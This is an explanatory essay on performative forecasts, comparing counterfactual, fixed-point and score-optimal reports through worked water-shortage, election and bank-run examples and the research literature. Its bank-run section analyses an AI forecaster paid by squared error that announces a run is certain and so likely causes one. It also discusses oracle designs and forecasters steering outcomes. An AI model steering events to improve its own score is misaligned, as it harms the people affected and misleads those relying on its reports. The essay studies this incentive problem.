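# What should an honest forecaster report when the forecast changes the outcome? Counterfactual, fixed-point and outcome-optimizing reports

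## Three answers to the same forecasting question

A performative forecast is one whose announcement changes the probability of the event it is about. Forecasts of traffic, prices, elections and epidemics, unlike forecasts of eclipses, are often performative because the people who hear them act on them. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would set off economic activity that would invalidate it. Later writers found conditions under which a public forecast can come true despite its own effects, but this doesn't settle which number an honest forecaster should give. The usual instruction is to report the true probability, but when the report changes the probability, more than one number fits that description.

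Take an invented town whose water utility announces, every May, the chance p of a shortage that summer. Residents who hear the forecast let their lawns go brown and fix their dripping taps, and the higher the announced chance, the more water they save. Once the utility has announced p, the actual chance of a shortage is

f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p.

The function f is the response function: the rule that gives the actual probability of the event once people have heard the forecast. An announcement of 0% leaves the chance of a shortage at 60%, and an announcement of 100% brings it down to 10%. Suppose that the utility knows f. Suppose also that if it keeps quiet, residents behave as they would after a forecast of 0%, so that silence leaves the chance at 60% too. (This second assumption does more work than it seems to.)

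An engineer at the utility who tries simply to say what she believes will find that her belief depends on what she announces. Before any announcement, she thinks 60%. But f(0.6) = 0.3, so once she announces 60%, she believes 30%. If she announces 30% instead, the right answer becomes 45%, and if she announces 45%, it becomes 37.5%. She needs to know which announcement to assume when forming her belief.

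### Working out the candidates

One answer is the counterfactual report, which is the probability the event would have if she announced no forecast. Here that is 60%, but it is correct only if she makes no announcement. If she announces 60%, residents save water and the probability falls to 30%.

Another standard asks for a number that is still correct after people have heard it. The fixed-point report is a forecast p that equals the probability it brings about, so that p = f(p). For the utility:

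p = 0.6 − 0.5p, so 1.5p = 0.6, so p = 0.4.

If the forecaster announces 40%, the chance becomes 40%, so 40% is a fixed point. Whether other response functions have a fixed point is a separate question. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, take the fixed point as their standard of honesty because listeners can plan by a report p if it is close to the resulting probability f(p). If the gap could be any size, they could draw no useful conclusion from the report.

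The remaining standard is the outcome-optimizing report, which the forecaster chooses for its results. The result may be either the forecaster's accuracy score or the town's welfare, so this standard has two versions.

The score needs some explanation. A scoring rule assigns a forecaster points or penalties according to what she announced and what then happened. Under squared error she loses (1 − p)² if the shortage comes and p² if it does not. Under the logarithmic rule she earns ln p if it comes and ln(1 − p) if it does not, which is never more than zero and falls without limit as she grows confident in the wrong outcome. Now suppose that the event has some chance q that no announcement can alter. Her expected squared error is

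q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

and it is smallest when p = q. The logarithmic rule also does best at p = q. Rules like these are proper scoring rules: reporting one's real belief is best, provided the report cannot affect the event. The proviso is an old one. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, who assumed outright that neither the forecaster nor the person paying her could influence the predicted event.

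The utility breaks that assumption. Its expected squared error has f(p) where q used to stand:

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = 0.6 − 1.7p + 2p².

This is smallest where 4p = 1.7, at p = 0.425. So 42.5% is the score-optimal report, the announcement with the best expected accuracy score when its own effect on the event is counted. The actual chance is then f(0.425) = 38.75%. A forecaster who cares only about her score will announce a number she knows is 3.75 percentage points too high.

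The wrong number has a lower expected error than the right one because the expected error, which can also be written as (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)), has two parts. The first term penalizes a mismatch between the announcement and the chance it produces. The second penalizes an event that is hard to predict, and it is largest when the chance is 50%. Announcing a number slightly above the fixed point, where the mismatch is zero, adds almost nothing to the first term, because the square of a small mismatch is tiny. But it persuades residents to save a little more, which moves the chance of a shortage further below 50% and makes the summer easier to predict. The same happens under the logarithmic rule, where the best report is also about 42.5%.

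The welfare-optimal report is the announcement that leads to the best result for the people affected, whether or not it is accurate. If the town cares only about avoiding a shortage, the utility should announce 100%, because that lowers the chance of a shortage, f(p), to its minimum of 10%.

| Report | Announced chance | Actual chance afterwards | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 60% | 30% | 0.30 |
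| Fixed-point | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Score-optimal | 42.5% | 38.75% | 0.23875 |
| Welfare-optimal | 100% | 10% | 0.90 |

Forecasts are calibrated when events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that events given a 40% chance happen 40% of the time. Over a hundred similar summers, if the utility announces a 40% chance of a shortage every May, about 40 of the summers bring one. If it announces 60%, about 30 do, and if it announces 100%, about 10 do. The fixed-point report, 40%, is therefore the only calibrated one of the three.

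A calibrated forecaster can still score badly, though. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, constructs an event whose chance is one percentage point above the announcement for announcements up to 50% and one point below it for higher ones. A forecaster who picks at random between 50% and a very slightly higher number will look calibrated to any test that treats nearly equal announcements alike. Her expected squared error is about 0.25, roughly the worst available. Had she announced 0%, the chance would have been 1% and her expected error 0.01. Such a large gap requires an event whose chance moves almost one for one with the forecast. In the water town, the fixed-point report comes within about half a percent of the best possible score.

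The three answers also differ in what it takes to check them. Records of past summers can confirm the 40% but not the 60%, because the utility makes an announcement every year and the records therefore include no summers without one. Confirming that 42.5% earns the best score would require knowing what would have happened after every other possible announcement. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) draw a similar contrast for machine-learning models in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. A model is performatively stable if no alternative beats it on the data it brings about, which can be checked using those data alone. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that model would itself bring about. Checking this requires considering how every other model would have changed the data.

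### Best score and best result

People who write about the "best outcome" of a forecast often treat the forecast's score and the welfare of those affected as the same thing. The formal definitions make this easy, because research on performative prediction looks for the forecast with the lowest loss after deployment, and the loss, a formula for how bad a result is, can be almost anything. In a footnote Perdomo gives two examples: the squared gap between forecast and outcome, and a loss that favours one particular outcome regardless of what anyone forecast. If the utility uses squared error as its loss, the optimal forecast is 42.5%. If it uses the shortage, the optimal forecast is 100%. Both are "performatively optimal". In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022), Kim and Perdomo complain that the usual formulation fixes a single loss, which means that somebody has already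 chosen between accuracy and results before the analysis starts.

Confusing the score-optimal report with the welfare-optimal one can do harm, because the two can lie on opposite sides of the fixed point. In the water town, both lie above it, and both make a shortage less likely than the fixed-point report does. In a drier town, where f(p) = 0.9 − 0.2p, the fixed-point report is 75%, but the score-optimal report is about 71.4%, after which the actual chance of a shortage is about 75.7%. The forecaster improves her score by understating the danger, because fewer people save water and a shortage that was already likely becomes slightly more likely and so easier to predict. The welfare-optimal report is still 100%, which would bring the chance down to 70%.

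Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a forecaster can earn a good score. She can learn, which means fitting her forecasts to the world as it is, or steer, which means pushing the world into a state that is easier to predict. A forecaster who steers to improve her score changes people's lives without regard for whether the change is good for them.

One problem with steering for welfare is that somebody must decide what counts as welfare. Announcing 100% was best on the assumption that saving water doesn't burden the residents. Suppose instead that a shortage counts as a loss of 1 and the bother of saving counts as a loss of p²/2. The expected total loss is then 0.6 − 0.5p + 0.5p², and the best announcement drops from 100% to 50%, although only the valuation has changed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a similar concern raised by Khosrowi, who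 argues that if modellers welcome the effects of their predictions, their values may shape the models in ways that undermine the models' credibility. Khosrowi also objects to always modelling people's responses and cancelling them out, since that may remove beneficial effects.

### No announcement and no response

The counterfactual report is easy to confuse with the chance of a shortage if the utility makes an announcement and nobody responds. Both are 60% in the example only because of the assumption about silence.

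The no-response number and the counterfactual report can differ, which is easier to see if we split f into its two steps. Let s, between 0 and 1, measure how much water the residents save. The chance of a shortage is 0.6 − 0.5s, and residents who hear a forecast p save s = p. If nobody saves, the chance is 60%, whether or not the utility announces anything. This is the no-response number. We can now drop the assumption that silence acts like a forecast of 0%, because residents can see the mud at the edge of the reservoir. Without a forecast, they might save as much as they would after a forecast of 20%. The chance with no announcement is then 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%, so the counterfactual report is 50%. The 60% figure applies only if residents ignore both the mud and the utility. A spokesman who presents it as "what would have happened without our warning" overstates the warning's effect by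 ten percentage points.

Withholding a forecast also affects people's behaviour. If the utility has issued a forecast every May for twenty years, a May without one will reassure some residents and alarm others, changing how much they save. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) account for this when they discuss oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. In one of their designs, a blank is one of the answers the oracle may give. They also warn that knowing nobody reads the answer isn't enough to determine what happens next. If people respond to a withheld answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the world without the first answer may contain the second, so a prediction about that world is no longer about a world without forecasts. A counterfactual report is therefore well defined only once someone has specified what withholding the forecast involves and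 what people do while it is withheld.

A conditional forecast gives the no-response number along with a forecast for each other possible response by the people who hear it. The utility could publish 60% for no saving, 35% for s = 0.5 and 10% for s = 1. Boeken and colleagues show that if an announcement can affect the shortage only through saving, and no hidden factor drives both the saving and the shortage, then none of these figures depends on what the utility announces, and each can be correct without any fixed-point calculation. But residents still don't learn how likely a shortage is unless they can guess how much their neighbours will save.

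### How far apart the answers lie

The water forecast is self-defeating because a higher announced chance produces a lower actual one, so f slopes down. Forecasts are self-fulfilling, and f slopes up, when a higher announced chance produces a higher actual one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give everyday examples of both. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it.

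Papers define "self-fulfilling" and "self-defeating" differently. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, uses "self-fulfilling" in a directional sense, for a public forecast that changes behaviour in ways that make the forecast outcome more likely. Boeken and colleagues define a self-defeating prophecy as one that causes itself to be incorrect, and Oesterheld and colleagues call any fixed point self-fulfilling. The utility's 40% forecast is self-defeating in the directional sense, because it cuts the chance of a shortage from 60% to 40%, but it is also a fixed point, because it is exactly right, so Oesterheld and colleagues would call it self-fulfilling. The directional sense is more useful for comparing the norms because it describes the whole response function rather than a single forecast that happens to be accurate.

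People often want a forecast to be self-defeating. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle to identify future risks hope for predictions that will negate themselves. The score-optimal report also depends on whether a warning raises or lowers the chance of a shortage. Suppose the residents are hoarders, who fill barrels and bathtubs when they hear a warning, so that f(p) = 0.24 + 0.4p. The fixed-point report is again 40%, but the score-optimal report is now 20%, which makes the actual chance 32%. The score-seeking forecaster exaggerates the danger to savers and plays it down to hoarders, in both towns pushing the chance of a shortage below 40%.

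All of these disagreements disappear when f is constant. If residents behave the same way whatever the utility announces, even if it announces nothing, and f(p) = 0.6 for every p, then the counterfactual, fixed-point and score-optimal reports are all 60%. Every announcement leads to the same outcome, so the welfare-optimal standard allows any report, including 60%.

The answers move further apart as the forecaster gains influence. Suppose the response function is 0.6 − bp, where p is the announced chance and b is how strongly residents react to it. The fixed-point report is then 0.6/(1 + b), which is 60% when b = 0, about 54.5% when b = 0.1 and 40% when b = 0.5. The counterfactual report stays at 60%. The forecaster can also do more good or harm as b grows, because raising the announcement from 0% to 100% lowers the actual chance by b.

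For the score-optimal report there is an exact relation. Setting the slope of the expected squared error to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½),

where f′(p) is the slope of f at p. So whenever the best report lies strictly between 0% and 100%, the misstatement equals the forecaster's influence multiplied by the distance of her report from 50%. In the original town that is −0.5 × −0.075 = 0.0375, the 3.75 points found above. Oesterheld and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same form for forecasts over any number of outcomes. The relation also explains an exception. At b = 0.2 the fixed-point report is exactly 50%, a small push in either direction makes the summer no easier to call, and the score-optimal report is 50% as well. More influence therefore widens the possible gap without widening the actual one at every step.

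*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the gap between the self-consistent forecast and the best-scoring one does widen steadily. It uses a biased coin whose bias shifts towards the forecast. With illustrative numbers in the paper's formulas, the probability of heads is 60% plus a fraction ε of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. With ε = 0, every standard gives 60%. With ε = 0.1, the self-consistent forecast is about 61.1% and the best-scoring forecast is 62.5%. With ε = 0.3, the self-consistent forecast is about 64.3% and the best-scoring forecast is 75%, although the coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time.

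## Election forecasts and the proof that a self-consistent forecast exists

If Morgenstern was right that public economic forecasts defeat themselves, a forecaster would usually have no fixed-point number to report, and the fixed-point report would be of little use as a standard. Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek, took the opposite view in a 1954 paper on elections. So did the economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) in *The Predictability of Social Events*, which dealt with the price of a commodity.

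Both papers distinguish a private prediction, which the forecaster keeps to herself, from a public one. They conclude that if she can get the private prediction right, she can also get a public one right, provided that people's reactions meet certain conditions. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, reads them as replies to the debate that the sociologist Robert Merton began in 1948 with his essay on self-fulfilling prophecies.

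### From a published vote share to a crossing point

An example with invented numbers illustrates Simon's argument. A mayor is running for re-election against one challenger, and a pollster knows that she will get 52% of the vote if nobody publishes a forecast. If he publishes a forecast that she will get a share s, some voters will read it and change their vote. In a bandwagon effect, they move towards the candidate the forecast shows ahead, and in an underdog effect, towards the one it shows behind. Let g(s) be the share the mayor gets after he publishes s. This is the same response function as before, with vote shares in place of probabilities.

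Voters in this town feel strongly for underdogs. Each point by which the published share exceeds 50% costs the mayor 1.5 points, and each point by which it falls short of 50% gains her 1.5. She never gains or loses more than 6 points in all. For published shares between 46% and 54%, then,

g(s) = 52 − 1.5(s − 50),

and beyond that range g stays flat, at 58% on the low side and 46% on the high side.

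If the pollster publishes his private figure of 52%, the mayor gets 49% and loses. Correcting the forecast to 49% doesn't make it accurate, because she would then get 53.5%, and if he corrected it to 53.5%, she would get 46.75%. If he kept correcting, his forecasts would end up alternating between 46% and 58% without ever settling. Anyone watching this would probably agree with Morgenstern.

But now draw g on a square chart, with the published share along the bottom and the actual share up the side, and add the diagonal on which the two are equal. At the left edge the pollster publishes 0% and the mayor gets 58%, so the curve starts above the diagonal. At the right edge he publishes 100% and she gets 46%, so it ends below. A curve that one can draw without lifting the pen cannot get from one side to the other without crossing the diagonal, and at the crossing the forecast is right:

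s = 52 − 1.5(s − 50), so 2.5s = 127, so s = 50.8.

If he publishes 50.8%, the mayor loses 1.2 of her 52 points and gets 50.8%.

The argument doesn't depend on the 1.5 or on the shape of the curve, as long as the curve is continuous. A vote share must lie between 0% and 100%, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, and must meet it somewhere. For a single number, this is the intermediate value theorem. Both 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the result to several quantities at once, such as the many prices an economist may want to forecast together.

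In a town with a mild bandwagon effect, where each published point above 50% gains the mayor half a point, the self-consistent forecast is 54%. So the same private figure of 52% leads to a public forecast of 50.8% in one town and 54% in the other. Both forecasts name the candidate who would have won anyway. A forecast that does so always exists if a published tie moves nobody, because the curve is then above the diagonal at 50% (the mayor gets 52%) and has to meet it somewhere to the right. (A steep enough bandwagon adds further crossings, including some at which the challenger wins.)

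### How strongly voters react

It is less clear whether real voters behave like those in either town. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* studies a period when British constituencies voted on different days, so late voters knew some early results. According to its introduction, scholars still dispute whether leaders normally pull further ahead or trailing parties catch up, and the answer may depend on the country and on whether voters react to opinion polls or to actual votes.

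The experiments don't agree well either. Fleitas (1971), in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects in Minimal-Information Elections*, studied contests in which voters know little about the issues and judge the candidates as personalities, as is typical of local nonpartisan elections. Poll results alone didn't make these voters switch, though they might seem the easiest to sway. But in a survey experiment with a national sample of Americans, Besco (2016) found that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind in the polls, especially if they often talked about their vote with other people. That looks more like reluctance to back a hopeless candidate than a steady pull towards the leader, in which case g would be nearly flat in close races and steep in lopsided ones.

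To calculate a fixed point, the pollster needs to know the slope of the curve as well as its direction. If the mayor loses b points for each published point above 50%, the self-consistent forecast is 2b/(1 + b) points below the private figure. This correction is 1.2 points when b = 1.5 and about 0.2 points when b = 0.1, and it stays below 2 points however large b gets. A poll of 1,000 people has a sampling error of about 3 points either way, so in a race this close the correction for an underdog effect is smaller than the sampling error.

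Forecasts of who will win are more sensitive to small shifts in support than forecasts of vote shares are. Suppose that results are normally distributed around the expected share with a standard deviation of 3 points. A candidate with an expected share of 52% then has about a 75% chance of winning, and one with an expected share of 50.8% has about a 61% chance. A shift of 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from a poll's sampling error, changes the probability of winning by about 14 points.

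### What counts as a reflexive prediction

An experiment can compare voters who saw a poll with voters who didn't. Philosophers of science have disagreed about whether such a comparison should be part of the definition of a reflexive prediction, their usual term for a forecast that affects its own truth. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, reviews the dispute, which began in earnest with a 1963 paper by R. C. Buck. In Buck's example, an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Growers believe him and plant other crops, so the glut doesn't happen.

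Buck set four conditions. First, the forecast would have had a different truth value if its publicity had been different, for example if a public forecast had stayed private. Second, people would not have held the beliefs that mattered if its publicity had been different. Third, people believed the forecast and acted on it, or would have done so had they heard it. Fourth, something about its publicity or the effects of that publicity was abnormal, or at least unexpected by the forecaster or by those discussing the case.

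Later philosophers wanted a simpler condition, and several settled on requiring that the way a forecast spreads help cause it to come out true or false. Harel objects that this is too broad. He imagines a scholar who predicts how many papers will appear in non-peer-reviewed journals. The number would have been one too high, but the scholar publishes the prediction in such a journal and so makes it true, although nobody has believed it or reacted to it.

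Harel calls a theory self-defeating if its predictions were true in an earlier period and false in a later one, people believed the later predictions, that belief explains how they reacted, and their reaction was enough to make those predictions false. He prefers comparing two periods to asking what would have happened if the forecast had stayed private, because a scientist can check the record of both periods but can't observe that alternative.

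The advantage seems smaller than he suggests. A theory of wheat prices may fail in its second year because of a drought. To blame the growers' reaction instead, a scientist has to judge that their reaction made the forecast false, and it is hard to see how she could do that without some view of what the price would have been if they hadn't reacted. She still needs such a view when she compares the two periods, although the comparison gives her evidence about it.

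The definitions also classify the pollster's 50.8% differently. It meets Buck's first condition, since it would have been false if he had not published it. On Harel's definition, the case is neither self-defeating nor self-fulfilling, because the pollster's method gave a correct private figure before publication and a correct public figure after it. Harel attributes a weaker version to Matthew Kopec, which requires only that publication change the probability of the event. This version comes closest to the idea of a performative forecast.

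The dispute was also about who can react to a forecast. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum described a computer that predicts a missile will miss and sends it a correction, and the missile then hits. Buck replied that the missile follows orders and holds no beliefs. Harel agrees that only agents with beliefs can react to a forecast, but sees no reason in principle why they must all be human.

### What the forecaster has to know

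The pollster could calculate 50.8% only because he knew g. Palacio-Vera explains that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's market needs to know every equation of the model, including the one for how far suppliers believe her, because each degree of belief has its own self-consistent price. The pollster likewise needs to know how far voters believe him. If they give him only half as much credence, so that each additional point in the published forecast lowers the mayor's vote share by 0.75 points, the correct forecast is about 51.1%, and publishing 50.8% would bring her 51.4%. So a correct public forecast may exist even if no forecaster ever finds it.

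In Palacio-Vera's own model, people revise their expectations after each mistake. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, while "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. If hermits make up a significant part of the group, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe her. If everyone is a tracker and believes her fully, she can be right in public even when no correct private forecast is possible, and the main obstacle is her credibility. He concludes that correct public predictions are largely confined to groups with many hermits, the self-defeating cases that Morgenstern's argument made look most hopeless.

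Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a general model of exchange under uncertainty and reached a less encouraging result. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

### When the curve jumps

Suppose that the local newspaper calls the mayor's seat "safe" whenever the published forecast reaches 51%. Nobody in this version of the town changes sides. Of every 100 people who would otherwise vote, 52 support the mayor, but four of those 52 stay at home if the newspaper calls her seat safe. She therefore gets 52% of the vote after any forecast below 51%, and ties with 48 votes each, or 50%, after any other. No forecast is right, because the curve jumps over the diagonal at 51%.

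Only a downward jump can remove the self-consistent forecast, because the curve starts above the diagonal and must jump down to get past without touching it. An upward jump, such as one caused by a sudden bandwagon, can't do this. If the curve falls by J points where it passes the diagonal, the better of the two forecasts on either side of the jump misses by no more than about J/2 points. In the "safe" town, J is 2 points, and a forecast of 51% misses by one point.

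This helps in judging the objections that Harel collects against the continuity assumption. One, from Karl Egil Aubert in 1982, is that vote shares aren't continuous. With ten voters, a candidate can get 10% or 20%, but not 15%. But with a million voters, the possible shares are only a ten-thousandth of a point apart, and the resulting error is about that small. Another objection is that voters see and remember rounded numbers. In the underdog town, a pollster who could publish only whole percentages would choose 51% and be off by half a point.

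Prices may be a more serious case. Richard Henshel pointed out that shops charge $39.99 because many customers refuse to pay $40, which suggests that demand drops sharply at the round number. A large drop could leave every forecast far from correct. Harel concludes only that a correct public forecast might not exist when people react in predictable ways like these, and that one has to examine each case.

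Harel considers two further kinds of reaction more damaging. In the first, people respond in ways that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose a physicist forecasts that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days, and an engineer who hears this invents a way to stop it. Harel argues that no response function can describe such a reaction in advance. He grants, though, that inventions also upset forecasts that nobody has heard. A forecaster who deals in probabilities could also allow some chance of an invention, even if she can estimate it only poorly.

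In the second kind, people set out to prove the forecaster wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to matching coins with an opponent who sees your coin first. They agreed that correct public prediction is then impossible, but they didn't think the case important in practice. Harel thinks it is important, and suggests that firms under a price cap may create shortages on purpose to discredit the officials who set the cap. He admits that the firms would hide this and that other explanations are possible.

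Suppose an opponent causes a yes-or-no event whenever the announced chance is below 50% and prevents it otherwise. The response function then drops from 1 to 0 at 50%, so every announced chance differs from the actual chance by at least 50 percentage points.

### Calibration by randomizing

Perdomo handles the jumps by letting the forecaster choose at random among several numbers, instead of requiring a single number to be right. Her forecasts need only match outcomes on average, both overall and under each of a chosen list of tests. In the "safe" town, she could toss a coin to choose between 51% and a number just below it. The mayor would get 50% half the time and 52% half the time, so the average forecast and the average result would both be about 51%.

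He proves that a forecaster can always do this if the outcome is bounded, no matter how it depends on the forecast, and even if she doesn't know the response function. She learns by forecasting repeatedly and tracking her errors. One method he uses, K29, works roughly as follows for a yes-or-no event.

1. After each round she records her error, which is 1 minus her forecast if the event happened and 0 minus her forecast if it didn't.
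2. For any number p that she might announce next, she adds up the past errors, giving more weight to those from forecasts close to p. Call the total S(p).
3. If S(1) is zero or more, she announces 1. If S(0) is zero or less, she announces 0. Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and she announces a p at which S(p) = 0.

The third step applies Simon's crossing argument to a different curve, S. The forecaster chose the weights herself, so S is continuous whatever the voters do, and she no longer has to assume that other people's behaviour is smooth. She announces a number at which the past errors balance or, at 0 and 1, one at which the next error can only offset them. No outcome can then push an existing imbalance further in the same direction. The total imbalance therefore grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, and the average imbalance shrinks towards zero.

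This holds even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, as in the coin game. Such an opponent can falsify every single forecast, as Grunberg and Modigliani said, but he can't stop the forecasts from being right on average. After n rounds, the forecaster makes each new forecast using one of her n past forecasting rules, picked at random.

The practical difficulty is the number of rounds required. Even for the simplest test, which checks only that forecasts and outcomes agree on average, the forecaster needs about 25,000 rounds before Perdomo's bound guarantees agreement within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Bounds of this kind are cautious, so she may need far fewer, but the rounds must be alike, with people reacting by the same rule throughout. National elections are far too infrequent to supply enough cases, though a large school system might.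 Perdomo mentions counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a cut-off, the kind of threshold that makes a response function jump.

### Calibrated and uninformative

In Perdomo's example of a calibrated forecaster with a poor score, the response function is

f(p) = p + 0.01 for p up to ½, and f(p) = p − 0.01 for p above ½.

No single announcement is a fixed point, but the forecaster can choose at random, with equal probability, between announcing 50% and announcing a number just above it. The event then happens 51% of the time after the first announcement and about 49% of the time after the second, so her errors cancel on average. An auditor who kept separate records for the two numbers could detect the one-point errors, but he would need roughly 10,000 forecasts of each kind to do so with any confidence.

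For p up to one half, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + 0.01(1 − 2p). The first term is the error that would remain if the forecast were exactly right, and the second is the small effect of the one-point gap. The errors for p above one half mirror those below it.

| Announced chance | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 11% | 0.098 |
| 25% | 26% | 0.1925 |
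| 50% | 51% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 74% | 0.1925 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

Every announcement in the table misses by one percentage point. With an even mix of 0% and 100%, the misses would cancel on average and the squared error would be only 0.01, but testing low and high forecasts separately would still reveal the misses. To pass every test that treats nearly equal announcements alike, the forecaster has to mix nearly equal numbers that miss in opposite directions. Such numbers exist only around 50%, where the event is hardest to predict, so she accepts a squared error 25 times as large as at 0% or 100%. Her forecast is always about 50% and explains none of the variation in outcomes, so her listeners learn almost nothing from it.

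A forecaster facing an opponent who sets out to falsify every forecast can also mix 50% with a number just below it, and her forecasts again look calibrated and have a squared error of about 0.25. That is the best anyone can do against this opponent, but about the worst against Perdomo's response function. An auditor who treated her two numbers as one would see nearly the same record in both cases. If he kept them apart, he could recognize the opponent, because the event would always happen after she announced the lower number and never after the higher. But neither record would include an announcement of 0% or 100%, so he couldn't tell from either one whether a better forecast had been available.

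Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. This is harder to accept when the event is an election. Suppose the forecast is about the mayor's re-election, with the same response function. The mayor almost certainly loses if the forecaster announces 0% and almost certainly wins if the forecaster announces 100%. Both announcements have an expected error of 0.01, so a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either, yet her choice will decide who governs the town.

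## A bank-run forecaster paid for accuracy

Perdomo's forecaster could announce 0% or 100% and expect the same score either way. In other cases a forecaster scores better by bringing about one particular outcome, which may be the one everybody wants to avoid. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper that publishes the chance p of a run on a bank, in which depositors rush to take out their money. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw theirs, and the chance of a run becomes

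f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The newspaper's forecaster is an AI system, but the calculation is the same for a person.

The product of the three brackets is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so publishing any of these forecasts makes the chance of a run equal to the forecast. Simon's argument guarantees at least one such forecast, and here there are three. A forecaster who wants to publish a fixed-point report can therefore tell readers that a run is unlikely, more likely than not, or very likely, and be right in each case.

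| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance afterwards | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 3.1% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

If she announces 100%, the product is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.036. Multiplying this by 1.5 gives a 0.054 probability of no run, so a run becomes 94.6% likely. Her squared error is 1 if there is no run and 0 if there is one, so her expected error is 0.054, which is lower than for any other announcement. A forecaster paid to minimize squared error will therefore tell the newspaper's readers that a run is certain, and will very probably cause one.

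If the only aim is to avoid a run, the welfare-optimal report is close to 0%, since announcing 0% leaves the chance of a run at 8.1%. (The exact optimum is about 0.7%, because the curve, which Oesterheld and colleagues describe as monotonic, dips by about a hundredth of a percentage point at its left end.) In the water town, the score-optimal report changed the chance of a shortage by little more than a point compared with the fixed-point report. Here the score-optimal report makes the chance of a run 86.5 points higher than the welfare-optimal report does.

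The function covers only what happens after a forecast is published, so it doesn't determine the counterfactual report. If readers would be as calm with no forecast in the newspaper as with a forecast of 0%, the counterfactual report is 8.1%, and publishing that figure raises the chance of a run to 9.3%.

### Accuracy and influence in one score

As the forecaster raises p slightly, her expected squared error changes with a slope of

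2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The part 2(p − f(p)) is what the slope would be if the chance of a run stayed where it was while she changed her number. Call it the accuracy term. It is zero when the announcement is correct. The part f′(p)(1 − 2p) is there because her number moves the chance of a run, and it can be called the influence term. If the best report lies strictly between 0% and 100%, the slope there must be zero, so the two terms cancel, which gives the relation that held in the water town:

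p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½).

At a fixed point the accuracy term is zero, so she can lower her expected error by changing her forecast unless the influence term is zero too. At 90% the slope of f is 0.64, so the influence term is 0.64 × (−0.8), or about −0.51, and she gains by announcing more than 90%. She also gains by going up from 60%. At 10% the term is positive, 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so she gains by going down. None of the three correct forecasts has the lowest expected error even among nearby forecasts. If she starts at 10%, she does best to go down to about 3.1%, where the two terms cancel. Her expected error keeps falling as she goes up from 60% or 90%, all the way to 100%.

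As in the water town, the influence term pushes her towards announcements that make the event easier to predict. Under every strictly proper rule (one on which the forecaster's real belief has a better expected score than any other report), the expected score of a correct forecast follows a curve that bends upwards like a bowl. Any point between two others on this curve is lower than at least one of them. So when there are several fixed points, the lowest or highest forecast always has the best expected score, and the 60% forecast never does. Other proper rules can score the two ends of the scale differently, but squared error gives 10% and 90% the same score. A forecaster whom the newspaper somehow restricted to correct forecasts, and paid by squared error, wouldn't care whether she left the bank fairly safe or almost certain to face a run.

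### No proper rule is immune

The logarithmic rule has the same problem as squared error. She avoids announcing 100% because the penalty would be unlimited if no run happened, but her best announcement is still about 97.3%, which makes a run 93.7% likely.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule always makes a fixed point the best-scoring report. For any such rule, and any number strictly between 0% and 100%, they construct a response function that has this number as its only fixed point, although another report scores better. They start with f(p) = p, where the event's probability always equals the forecast, so the forecaster can choose the probability and prefers an extreme one. Then they move the function's values slightly towards the chosen number. For example, f(p) = 0.06 + 0.9p has a single fixed point, at 60%, where the expected squared error is 0.24. If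 the forecaster announces 100%, the event happens 96% of the time and her expected error is 0.04.

In this example, her announcement is 40 points from the only fixed point but only 4 points higher than the probability of a run that results from it. A report can therefore be nearly accurate and still be far from the fixed point, and a check on her record would test only accuracy.

A second theorem shows that if the response function is drawn at random from a smooth and well spread-out family of curves, score-optimal reports are almost never fixed points, except perhaps at 0% or 100%. A fixed point strictly between 0% and 100% can be score-optimal only if the influence term is zero there. Under squared error, this requires either that the fixed point is exactly 50% or that the response curve is flat at that point, and both have probability zero under the random draw.

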